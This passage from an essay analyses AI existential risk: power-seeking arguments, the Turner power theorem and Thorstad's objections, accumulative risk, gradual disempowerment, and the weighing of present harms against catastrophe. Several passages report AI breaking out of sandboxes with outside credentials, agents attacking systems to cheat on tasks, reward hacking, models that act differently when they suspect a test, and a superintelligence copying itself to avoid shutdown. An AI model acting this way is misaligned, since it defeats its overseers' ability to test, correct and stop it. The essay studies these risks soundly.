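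The step to power-seeking relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that, whatever its goal, an AI will probably achieve more of it with more resources and none of it if someone switches the AI off. An AI could harm people without hating them. Stephen Hawking compared this to the manager of a hydroelectric project flooding an anthill that is in the way. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that anyone could simply switch off a superintelligence, since it could copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it running.

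A monopolist could also build a misaligned superintelligence, but a race makes this more likely by cutting the time for alignment research, drawing people and money away from it, and making rivals too secretive to cooperate. A race can also lead officials to accept more danger. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials might tolerate a greater than 10 percent risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind.

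The number of developers matters too, because the least cautious one may decide the outcome. If ten developers each independently had a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance of at least one making that mistake would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

So far, people have observed AI breaking rules, deceiving users or escaping from test environments. The claims that a superintelligence would seek power over everyone, and that it would succeed, are extrapolations.

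### Models that suspect a test

Developers look for dangerous behavior before they release a model. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. In one test, Anthropic ran the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, after weakening the barriers. The model used files or login credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

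This is a large improvement, and it is evidence against the idea that models inevitably become harder to control as they become more capable. But Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in the real world harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested a pre-release version. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

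Suppose a model never breaks the rules when it classifies a situation as a likely test, and breaks them half the time otherwise. If it classifies 96 percent of tests this way, testers will see it break the rules in half of the remaining 4 percent, or 2 percent of all tests. In ordinary use, where nothing looks like a test, it would break them 50 percent of the time.

Neither result shows that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. A model can mention a possible test and then do what it would have done anyway. Testers can check by comparing the cases in which it suspected a test with those in which it did not, but they have little to compare if it was unsuspecting in only 4 percent of cases.

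A model that wrongly suspects it is being tested can also be dangerous, because it may do things in the real world that it would otherwise avoid, as the Claude models may have done in the break-ins of summer 2026.

Anthropic's low rating is therefore reasonable evidence about one model but weak evidence about its successors. It provides little evidence about superintelligence, which might recognize every test.

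### Whether useful power leads to catastrophic ambition

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for most goals but denies that this shows what an AI would do. He separates three claims:

- Power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
- A wide range of agents would in fact seek power.
- A wide range of agents would seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose its own if they succeeded.

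Carlsmith's argument depends on the claim that AI would permanently disempower humanity in pursuit of its goals, but most of its defenders argue only that power is useful. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An AI would have to care very little about anything else to disempower humanity for the sake of its goals.

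Misalignment alone doesn't make an AI dangerous, because it comes in degrees. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. Researchers have found more worrying cases. In one experiment, a simulated agent earned rewards for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. But Thorstad notes that many of these systems were very simple, while language models understand a good deal about what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

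GPT-4o's answer shows that a model can state the right principle, but not that it will act on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also built on language models, and they broke rules they understood. However, they were trying to cheat on their tasks, which is a much more limited goal than ruling the world.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. Thorstad examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, about an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

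Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in the present state, and V*(s) is the total reward from the best plan that starts there. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. E means the average over all the goals the agent might have. The result is roughly the average reward per step that the agent can expect from its next move onward.

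Turner and colleagues proved that, for most goals, states with more options give an agent at least as much power as states with fewer. "Most" here means most of the ways to assign the same rewards to different states. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two states and stay in the one it prefers. There are six ways to assign the values 3, 2 and 1 to these three outcomes, and shutting down is best in only two of them. If the room had 99 states, shutting down would be best in 1 percent of cases. They conclude that AI would tend to resist shutdown, and conjecture that it would gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

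Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with 100 harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If the other room still has two states, Dreamland is best in 100 cases out of 102. Either adding such states is a very easy way to make AI safe, or the number of available states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

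He thinks it is a poor guide, because an agent acts on the goals it has, not on every possible rearrangement of them. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that doesn't make a decent person more likely to harm her. Training also does not assign goals at random, and even an AI that resisted shutdown would not necessarily want to disempower humanity.

These objections seriously weaken the theorem as evidence for catastrophe. They show that people who predict a takeover must assume more about what AI will want, not that a takeover is unlikely. A race may justify some of those assumptions. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to demand AI that serves their own interests, and systems that put power first to gain influence at the expense of those that do not. Developers would then select for power-seeking, so people who predict a takeover would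 not need to show that intelligence leads to it. But an AI that seeks power for its government would still be quite different from one that seeks power over everyone, including that government.

More basically, Fearon questions whether anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people by hypothesis cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk. This is a fair answer to the claim that inconceivable dangers are improbable, but it gives no reason to think that danger from superintelligence is probable.

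### Sixty years without an intelligence explosion

Other sceptics argue from the historical record. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, notes that I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965 and that nobody had seen one by November 2025. According to El Louadi, attempts to make AI improve itself had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then stalled, and people rather than AI had devised every major advance in how models work. Performance had risen smoothly with computing power, without sudden acceleration. El Louadi also thinks that models' habit of flattering their users suggests too much deference to people more than it suggests cold ambition.

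El Louadi finds that each advance in AI is taking more human effort, when it should take less if AI were beginning to improve itself. Yearly research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6. El Louadi concludes that governments should focus on the harms they can observe, such as lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies.

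The MMLU comparison is weak. The test has a maximum score of 100 percent, so gains must shrink as models approach it, however fast the models are improving at other things. The sixty years without an explosion are also weaker evidence than they seem. For most of that time, no computer could do AI research, so an explosion that requires AI systems capable of such research could not have started.

In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 percent in March. The estimate covers only tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates ranged from 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users to 79 percent for monitoring training runs.

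A simple calculation shows how smooth progress on such tasks could still lead to a sudden acceleration. Imagine that research consists of equally long tasks done one after another, and that those an agent can do take no time. If agents do a share a of the tasks, research goes 1/(1 − a) times as fast:

| Share of tasks that agents do | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 23% | 1.3 times |
| 46% | 1.9 times |
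| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Most of the acceleration comes at the end, so not seeing it halfway is weak evidence that it will never come. The same calculation also supports the sceptics' view, because a few tasks that agents cannot do are enough to hold up everything else. Real research also has to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

OpenAI's figures show AI doing part of the work of building its successors, which El Louadi had classed as unobserved. They do not show an intelligence explosion, since people still choose the tasks and the company measured its own agents. El Louadi concedes that data through 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration. El Louadi's argument was reasonable when it appeared. A year later, it is much weaker on self-improvement but still holds for takeover, which nobody has observed.

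### Collapse after many smaller harms

Takeover by superintelligence is a decisive risk, meaning an existential risk that arrives through one sudden, overwhelming event. Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risk with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes it to collapse. An accumulative catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence or any single AI that is dangerous by itself.

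Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a thought experiment set in 2040, which begins with harms in separate areas. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use millions of hijacked household devices to attack power and communication networks. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens so closely that many no longer say what they think. The world economy has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one.

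These harms weaken the institutions that would normally limit them, and some reinforce themselves. For example, when citizens resist surveillance, the government responds with more of it, which weakens democratic institutions each time. People who cannot tell real documents from fake ones stop trusting the authorities, who then find it harder to deal with unemployment or crime.

In one scenario, an AI-run cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Unstable financial markets crash, and riots break out. Governments can't restore order because people no longer believe what they hear, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail as well. Countries busy with their own emergencies can't organize a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

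Some of the early stages have small precedents. Criminals have used deepfakes to deceive Jin Dong's fans, and AI agents have attacked computers on their own. The rest of the sequence is invented, including the most important part, in which separate harms combine and recovery becomes impossible. A race could contribute at several points, by leading developers to deploy less thoroughly tested systems at the same time and by making governments less willing to help one another.

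A common objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing the COVID-19 pandemic as a regional crisis that quickly disrupted the whole world. The example supports the claim that crises now spread globally, but not that they would end humanity's prospects, since most economies and daily life recovered within a few years.

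### Losing influence without a shock

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower catastrophe that requires neither a power-seeking AI nor a collapse. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems depend on people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can ignore them completely.

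As AI takes over more of this work, the dependence weakens. Competition drives the change, because a company that keeps people in jobs that AI can do better or more cheaply loses business to one that does not. Governments face similar pressure from other governments. People gradually lose the bargaining power that came from being needed, even if each replacement is sensible and the AI does exactly what its owner wants. Losses in one area also make losses in others worse. For instance, a company that no longer needs workers can use its wealth to influence the laws that protect them.

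Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people have less influence than before but may still live comfortably, perhaps better than today. In the absolute kind, they can no longer meet even their basic needs. The comfortable stage could hide the danger, since people who are getting richer have little reason to object.

One version of the argument concentrates on work. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), AI displaces people from paid jobs until they can't afford to survive. The same study defines gradual loss of control as an accumulation of disruptions that ends in a critical event, which is closer to Kasirzadeh's account. The two ideas are easy to confuse, but they differ in ways that matter for prevention:

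| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems that cause separate harms | AI that replaces people, often by working well |
| Whether it needs a shock | The takeover is the shock | Yes | No |
| What a race adds | Less time for alignment | More harms at once and less time to repair them | Pressure to replace people before rivals do |
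| Most useful warning sign | AI that seeks power or hides its aims | Slower recovery from similar shocks | People lose income and political influence as AI does more |

### Thresholds, contrary evidence and recovery

Accumulative risk depends on a threshold beyond which society can no longer absorb a shock. Kasirzadeh suggests estimating it from risk assessments, past trends, expert opinion and continuous monitoring, but does not give a value or say who should choose one, though the choice would have large consequences. A developer would prefer a high threshold so it could continue for longer, while an official who expects blame for a disaster might prefer a low one. Kasirzadeh compares the monitoring to the work of financial regulators, who watch for dangers to the whole banking system. But banking crises happen often enough for regulators to learn from their mistakes, which may not be true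 of AI catastrophes.

Gradual disempowerment has no single breaking point, but it still involves a point after which people cannot regain the influence they have lost. That point might be just as hard to foresee as a sudden breaking point.

Both hypotheses also need some possible observation that would count against them. Otherwise, supporters could treat both harms and their absence as signs of a coming catastrophe. One test of the accumulative hypothesis would be to compare the effects of similar shocks over time. If power cuts or cyberattacks of the same size caused shorter disruptions each year while the use of AI grew, society would be getting more resilient, contrary to the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh also proposes computer simulations of how harms interact. These could show which assumptions lead to collapse, but not whether those assumptions are true.

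Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure how much influence people retain. Their hypothesis would look weaker if AI took over a large share of the work while ordinary people kept their share of income and could still vote out a government that ignored them. A fall in wages alone would not confirm it, because wages have fallen before and recovered.

The most important test is whether ordinary recovery keeps gradual harms from leading to collapse. For example, a society might start with 10 points of resilience, lose 2 a year to AI harms, and collapse if a shock is larger than the points it has left. If repairs restore 2 points a year, it stays at 10, but if they restore only 1, it falls to 4 after six years, and a shock of 5 that it could have survived at the start destroys it. Kasirzadeh in effect claims that accumulating damage also slows the repairs.

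Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that both accounts underestimate how well societies can repair the damage. He argues that they include only feedback that makes the danger worse and treat people as onlookers, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also thinks a worldwide slide in one direction is unlikely because countries differ. He expects the European Union's worker protections to absorb some of the damage from lost jobs, while the Chinese government can control how companies deploy AI.

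He goes further, suggesting that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval that changes or stops its development. He calls this a "social singularity". The September 2026 calls for a slowdown fit a mild form of this idea, since they responded to dangers that had mostly not arrived.

The criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries and describes a society that becomes less able to correct itself. Resistance does not always help. In the surveillance example, it leads to more surveillance, and Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by the cases that someone survived to describe.

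Gradual disempowerment raises a harder problem for this reply. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. If AI could write every film and harvest every field, a strike would cost the employer nothing, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolt. Past resistance is therefore good evidence that people will object, but weaker evidence that their objections will work. Resistance may be most effective while companies and governments still depend on the people who object.

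In most cases, ordinary recovery probably stops one harm from leading to the next, since societies have survived many combinations of unemployment, propaganda and war. Whether it would keep doing so depends on how fast the harms arrive. Competition matters most through its effect on that speed, because courts, schools and legislatures cannot speed up their work to match developers.

### If present harms are early stages of a catastrophe

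If the accumulative hypothesis is right, working on some present harms also helps reduce existential risk. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications, and those that do are the ones that weaken a society's ability to recover. Deepfakes that destroy trust in public information would therefore matter beyond the harm to their direct victims, while more expensive phones would hardly matter. Governments would also have a reason to make society more resilient to shocks, for example by providing backup power for hospitals or a way to confirm that an official announcement is real. These measures would also help in a storm or a war.

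Present harms deserve attention because they hurt people, even if they are not early stages of anything larger. But in that case, reducing them would do little to prevent catastrophe. A world with honest chatbots and fair hiring tools could still lose control of a superintelligence. Preventing that would take separate work on alignment and closer supervision of the few developers able to build such a system. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that watch for harms in different sectors, which would cover both possibilities but cost more.

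Gradual disempowerment leads to different priorities again, because fixing AI's faults would not prevent it and might speed it up. An employer is more likely to replace its staff with AI that is reliable and unbiased than with AI that makes embarrassing mistakes. The remedy would have to preserve people's income and political influence after companies and governments no longer need their work. Better testing, the obvious answer to a hurried product launch, would do almost nothing toward that.

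## How to weigh present harms against possible catastrophes

A government with a fixed budget for AI safety could spend it on making chatbots respond better to users in crisis, or on supervising the few developers that might build a superintelligence. One argument for preventing catastrophes is that so much is at stake, while one for reducing present harms is that the victims are real people and there are known ways to help them. Both arguments depend on premises that a reasonable person could reject.

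### The argument from stakes

The case for putting catastrophes first has four premises:

1. AI has more than a negligible chance of causing a catastrophe.
2. A catastrophe would be far worse than the present harms of AI.
3. The right way to compare harms is to multiply probability by severity.
4. Effort made now can lower the probability of a catastrophe.

If all four are true, money spent on preventing a catastrophe may reduce expected harm more than the same money spent on present harms, even if the catastrophe is unlikely.

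Nobody has data on the end of humanity, so critics object that any probability is a guess. Grey and Segerie cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 14.4 percent on average, although individual estimates range from effectively zero to near certainty. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio has given a figure of 20 percent, and Yampolskiy one of 99.9 percent. Many people who give such figures don't specify a time period, and some mean only extinction while others include humanity permanently losing power.

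People's estimates can also change in a single evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among 89 audience members, the median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 percent before the talk to 70 percent afterwards. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to come, so its views don't indicate what the public thinks, but the change shows that people aren't firmly committed to these estimates.

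The philosopher Price (2024) replies in *Big bang, low bar* that people who manage risks often have to work with rough judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. No large trial could have settled the matter. Two of the shuttle program's 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers' rough estimate was much closer than the managers' figure. However, the engineers had experience with the shuttle to draw on, and nobody yet has comparable experience with a superintelligence.

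The premise requires only that the probability is not negligible, which many specialists believe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites another 2023 result, in which 38 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and all of them answered on the assumption that such AI would exist.

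Eight billion deaths would be worse than everything AI has done so far, but many of the catastrophes under discussion would be much smaller, and present harms are larger than incident counts suggest. A defender of the argument can reply that these catastrophes would still be far larger than present harms. Even if AI now contributed to 10,000 deaths a year, it would take a century to reach a million. This reply works for death tolls but is less convincing when the catastrophe is a financial loss.

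When risks are weighed by multiplying probability by severity, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths counts the same as 100 certain deaths. Many people think this is wrong, because probably nobody will die in the first case, while 100 people are sure to die in the second. Defenders of the method answer that, over many decisions, a government that follows expected values will save more lives than one that always puts preventing certain deaths first. This argument is weaker for extinction, which can happen only once, so the results can't average out over many cases.

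Price defends the more modest principle that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could kill everyone. Even a 1-in-10-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths.

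One view holds that people who dismiss a possible catastrophe should have to meet a much higher standard of proof than people who want others to consider it. That is reasonable, but deciding that a risk deserves consideration doesn't justify spending money on it first. Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. An emergency room can rule out a heart attack with a few tests, whereas a long pause in AI development might delay a medicine that would have saved many lives.

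Critics question whether safety work can lower the probability of a catastrophe. They say that researchers do not know how to align a superintelligence and may be preparing for a technology very different from the one that arrives. Defenders can point to measurable progress, such as the large drop in how often Anthropic's newest model misused credentials from outside its sandbox. Better behavior in a test is some evidence that the work is useful, but nobody knows how much the work changes the chance of a catastrophe.

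### Counting future generations

Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future should be a leading moral priority, because most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. This view makes the argument from stakes much stronger. If humanity could survive another 10,000 years with 100 million births a year, somewhat fewer than today, extinction would prevent a trillion lives as well as ending eight billion. That total is about 126 times the number of people alive now.

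Critics can deny that it would be a loss if a trillion future people never existed. Thorstad lists three reasons they could give, but does not pursue them. One is that creating a happy person doesn't make the world better, since nobody is worse off for never having existed. Another is that future people might suffer. The last is that whatever replaces humanity might be wiser and more numerous than people.

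Longtermists can respond to each objection. Most people think it would be wrong to bury waste that will poison children in 200 years, so people not yet born seem to matter. But this shows only that it is wrong to harm people who will exist, not that it is bad if they never exist. The possibility of future suffering is a reason to care about what the long-run future is like, though perhaps less of a reason to care about how long it lasts. And there would be little reason to think that an AI that had killed everyone was wise.

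Someone who rejects all these replies can still accept the argument from stakes, because the deaths of the eight billion people now alive would be terrible even if future lives did not matter.

### Discounting for time and for uncertainty

Economists usually give later costs and benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate r, a harm t years away gets 1/(1 + r)^t of the weight of the same harm today. With r at 3 percent and t at 50, this is about 23 percent.

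| Years until the harm | Weight at 1% a year | Weight at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 86% |
| 50 | 61% | 23% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.00004% |

Discounting makes good sense for money. At 3 percent interest, $23 invested today will grow to about $100 in 50 years, enough to pay a $100 bill due then. Future people may also be richer, so a dollar would matter less to them. Neither reason applies directly to deaths, since a death in 2076 is as bad for the person who dies as a death today. A 3 percent rate would also make one death now outweigh more than two million deaths in 500 years, which hardly anyone believes. The strongest reason to discount lives is practical, because money saved now might grow and pay for more rescues later.

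The discount rate hardly matters for a danger five years away. At 3 percent a year, the harm keeps 86 percent of its weight. If the experts who expect superintelligence around 2030 are right, an ordinary discount rate can't justify dismissing the danger. But the rate matters a great deal for longtermism. At 3 percent, 100 million births a year forever have a present value of 100 million ÷ 0.03, or about 3.3 billion lives, fewer than the number of people now alive.

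Uncertainty is a different reason for giving less weight to the future. A danger may disappear before it arrives, or new technology may make today's precautions useless. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that one of these happens, work done now has a 59 percent chance of still being useful in five years and a 0.5 percent chance in 50. AI changes fast enough that this rate is plausible for some technical research, though less so for laws and institutions. A forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2076 has presumably already allowed for the possibility that something prevents it, so discounting the forecast for that possibility would count it twice.

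Uncertainty also creates a difficulty for longtermists who think the world is very dangerous. If humanity has a 1 percent chance of dying out every year, it can expect about 100 more years and 10 billion more births, rather than a trillion. Escaping one danger from AI is then worth much less, because another danger would probably end humanity soon afterwards. To expect a trillion births, a longtermist has to believe that the danger is high now but will become very low.

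### The argument from certainty and justice

A 2023 editorial in Nature, which Price criticizes, asked people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The strongest case for this priority also has four premises:

1. AI is already harming people, while a catastrophe is only a possibility.
2. Many of the victims are disadvantaged, and few had any say in the decisions that harmed them.
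3. People already know remedies that would help.
4. A society owes more to identifiable victims whom it knows how to help than to people who may never be harmed.

Some present harms are certain, such as the losses of fans who sent money to a fake Jin Dong. Opponents can say that others are less certain than they look, because a court may need years to decide whether a chatbot contributed to one death, and nobody knows how many such deaths there have been worldwide. Doubt about one case, however, does not make the whole pattern doubtful.

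Some evidence suggests that the people harmed by AI are not those who make decisions about it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked AI experts who was vulnerable to each of 24 AI risks and who was responsible for addressing it. For nearly all the risks, the experts rated users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable, but the affected public as only minimally or moderately responsible. They assigned most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

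However, the experts saw the same mismatch for risks that could be catastrophic, such as cyberattacks. Poor people would also have the least protection if food or electricity ran out. So the unfairness is a reason to make developers more careful generally, and only partly a reason to put present harms first. People who favor putting present harms first can answer that a biased tool adds to a disadvantage people already have, and that preventing a catastrophe would leave those people as badly off as before.

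Known remedies include checking hiring software for bias and having a person take over when a chatbot user talks about suicide. A remedy that sounds sensible can still fail. Longer standard testing of GPT-4o, for example, might have missed the dangers of a relationship lasting months. But if a new safeguard doesn't reduce harm, its designers can find out within a year or two and try something else, while people who work on preventing extinction may never learn whether they succeeded.

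The appeal to identifiable victims is the most controversial premise. People will spend millions to rescue one trapped miner but much less on safer mines. Critics regard this as a bias, since a future victim is just as real as one already identified. The premise also gives little support to most programs against present harms, because they protect future users whom nobody can name yet. Today's identifiable victims are people like the Raines, who may be owed compensation and an honest account of what happened.

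The duty to compensate is important, and expected-harm reasoning tends to miss it. A company that has wrongfully injured someone can't excuse itself by giving the money it owes them to a program that prevents more deaths elsewhere. Because the company would pay, compensation need not reduce the budget for preventing catastrophes.

### Two programs compared

Suppose a government can afford one of two programs, which cost the same. Program A improves how medical and companion chatbots respond in emergencies. It has a 90 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and otherwise prevents none, so it prevents 0.9 × 5,000 = 4,500 deaths in expectation. Program B pays for inspectors who look for dangerous capabilities at frontier developers. It matches Program A if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 4,500 divided by the number of deaths the catastrophe would cause:

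| Deaths in the catastrophe | Cut in probability needed to match Program A |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.45 percentage points, or 1 in 222 |
| 800 million | 1 in 178,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 1.8 million |
| 8 billion, plus a trillion lives that never begin | 1 in 224 million |

Discounting at 3 percent changes little if the catastrophe is five years away and the deaths that Program A prevents are immediate. For a million deaths, Program B would then need a cut of 0.52 points rather than 0.45. If the catastrophe were 50 years away, it would need almost 2 points.

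Giving priority to the disadvantaged also changes the comparison less than one might expect. If each death that Program A prevents counted double, Program B would have to reduce the probability of a catastrophe by 0.9 percentage points to match it if the catastrophe would kill a million people, or by 1 in 890,000 if it would kill eight billion. Doubling only Program A's count overstates its advantage, because many victims of a global catastrophe would be disadvantaged too.

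The ranking depends mostly on tractability, meaning how much a given effort would reduce a risk. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the inspectors develop a reliable test, a 50 percent chance that the developers who matter then act on the results, and a 3 percent chance that this prevents a catastrophe that would have killed a million people. Program B then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.0045, or 0.45 percentage points, which makes the two programs equal. But all three numbers are guesses. If each should be half as high, the effect is an eighth as large and Program B prevents about 560 deaths in expectation. If the first two are right and the last should be 6 percent, it prevents 9,000.

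No experiment can replace these guesses, because detecting a drop in the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.55 percent would require tens of thousands of comparable worlds. Researchers could at least study the intermediate steps, such as how often inspectors find a dangerous capability deliberately hidden in a test model, or how often developers change their plans as a result. Competition matters when developers decide whether to change their plans, because one with close rivals may ignore a warning it would otherwise have accepted.

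The size of a risk also limits how much a program can reduce it. To match Program A, Program B must lower the risk by 0.45 percentage points. That is about a twentieth of a 10 percent risk and almost half of a 1 percent risk. If the risk is only 0.35 percent, Program B can't match Program A even by eliminating it. For extinction, by contrast, the necessary cut is so small that almost any estimate above zero favors Program B.

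### Small probabilities of vast harm

If a 1-in-224-million improvement is enough to justify priority, supporters of almost any project could claim priority for it by mentioning extinction. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises to bring him a huge reward tomorrow. However little the man believes the stranger, a large enough promised reward would make handing over the wallet look worthwhile in an expected-value calculation.

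Price accepts that the objection is reasonable but thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that experts give are "very far from tiny". He is right about the probabilities. But a government choosing a program needs to know how much the program would change the probability of disaster, and that change could be tiny even if the danger is large.

A small change in the risk of extinction is not always a reason for suspicion, since many small contributions can add up. Suppose 1,000 programs make equal contributions that together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Each program lowers it by only 1 in 100,000, but with eight billion people at risk, that prevents 80,000 deaths in expectation. The whole effort would not be a Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates the decision. A useful test is therefore whether all work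 of that kind together would make a noticeable difference.

Some people would rather ignore every probability below a fixed level, such as 1 in 10 million. This rule lets them refuse the mugger, but it would also give no weight to any of ten thousand precautions that each lowered a risk by 1 in 20 million, although together they would lower it by 1 in 2,000.

A better safeguard is to ask for evidence that a program helps at all. Program B could backfire, for example if the inspectors' methods showed rivals how to build more capable models. If nobody can tell whether a program lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 224 million or raises it by the same amount, its expected benefit is roughly zero, however many future lives are at stake. This problem usually affects arguments that can justify a program only by counting a trillion future people, and is much smaller when the argument rests on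 people alive today and on a reduction in risk large enough to explain step by step.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

The same study of 24 risks, released in June 2026, is the broadest recent attempt to compare AI dangers. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can change their minds. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

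For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Each expert did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would take no additional precautions, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity without new precautions | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
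|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means an AI race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if no new precautions are taken. With precautions, five were still above 10 percent. Three of those are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). Many people consider these two present harms, so the experts' answers do not support simply ranking the futurists' concerns first.

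The fall from 16.6 to 7 percent for competitive dynamics could mean that the experts think a race is unusually easy to make safer, but the researchers caution that a risk that starts high also has more room to fall. That can't fully explain the fall, since dangerous capabilities started higher and fell by about the same number of points. However, partly different groups of experts rated the two risks, and they may have imagined quite different precautions. The researchers did not ask what any precaution would cost or how well it would work, so the study does not provide the number most needed to compare Programs A and B.

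"Catastrophe" also had a broad meaning. It covered more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The first two thresholds are equivalent only if a death is valued at $100,000, but regulators in rich countries usually value preventing a death at millions of dollars. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that in a year. Readers therefore cannot multiply 16.6 percent by a million deaths, because some of the 16.6 percent may reflect expensive accidents that kill few people.

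The percentages for different risks shouldn't be added together or combined as if the risks were independent. Treating 18 risks of 10 percent each as independent would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The researchers did not ask for a combined probability, and they point out that the catastrophes are probably connected. For example, one cyberattack that followed a rushed release could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons.

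### Why forecasting tournaments give lower numbers

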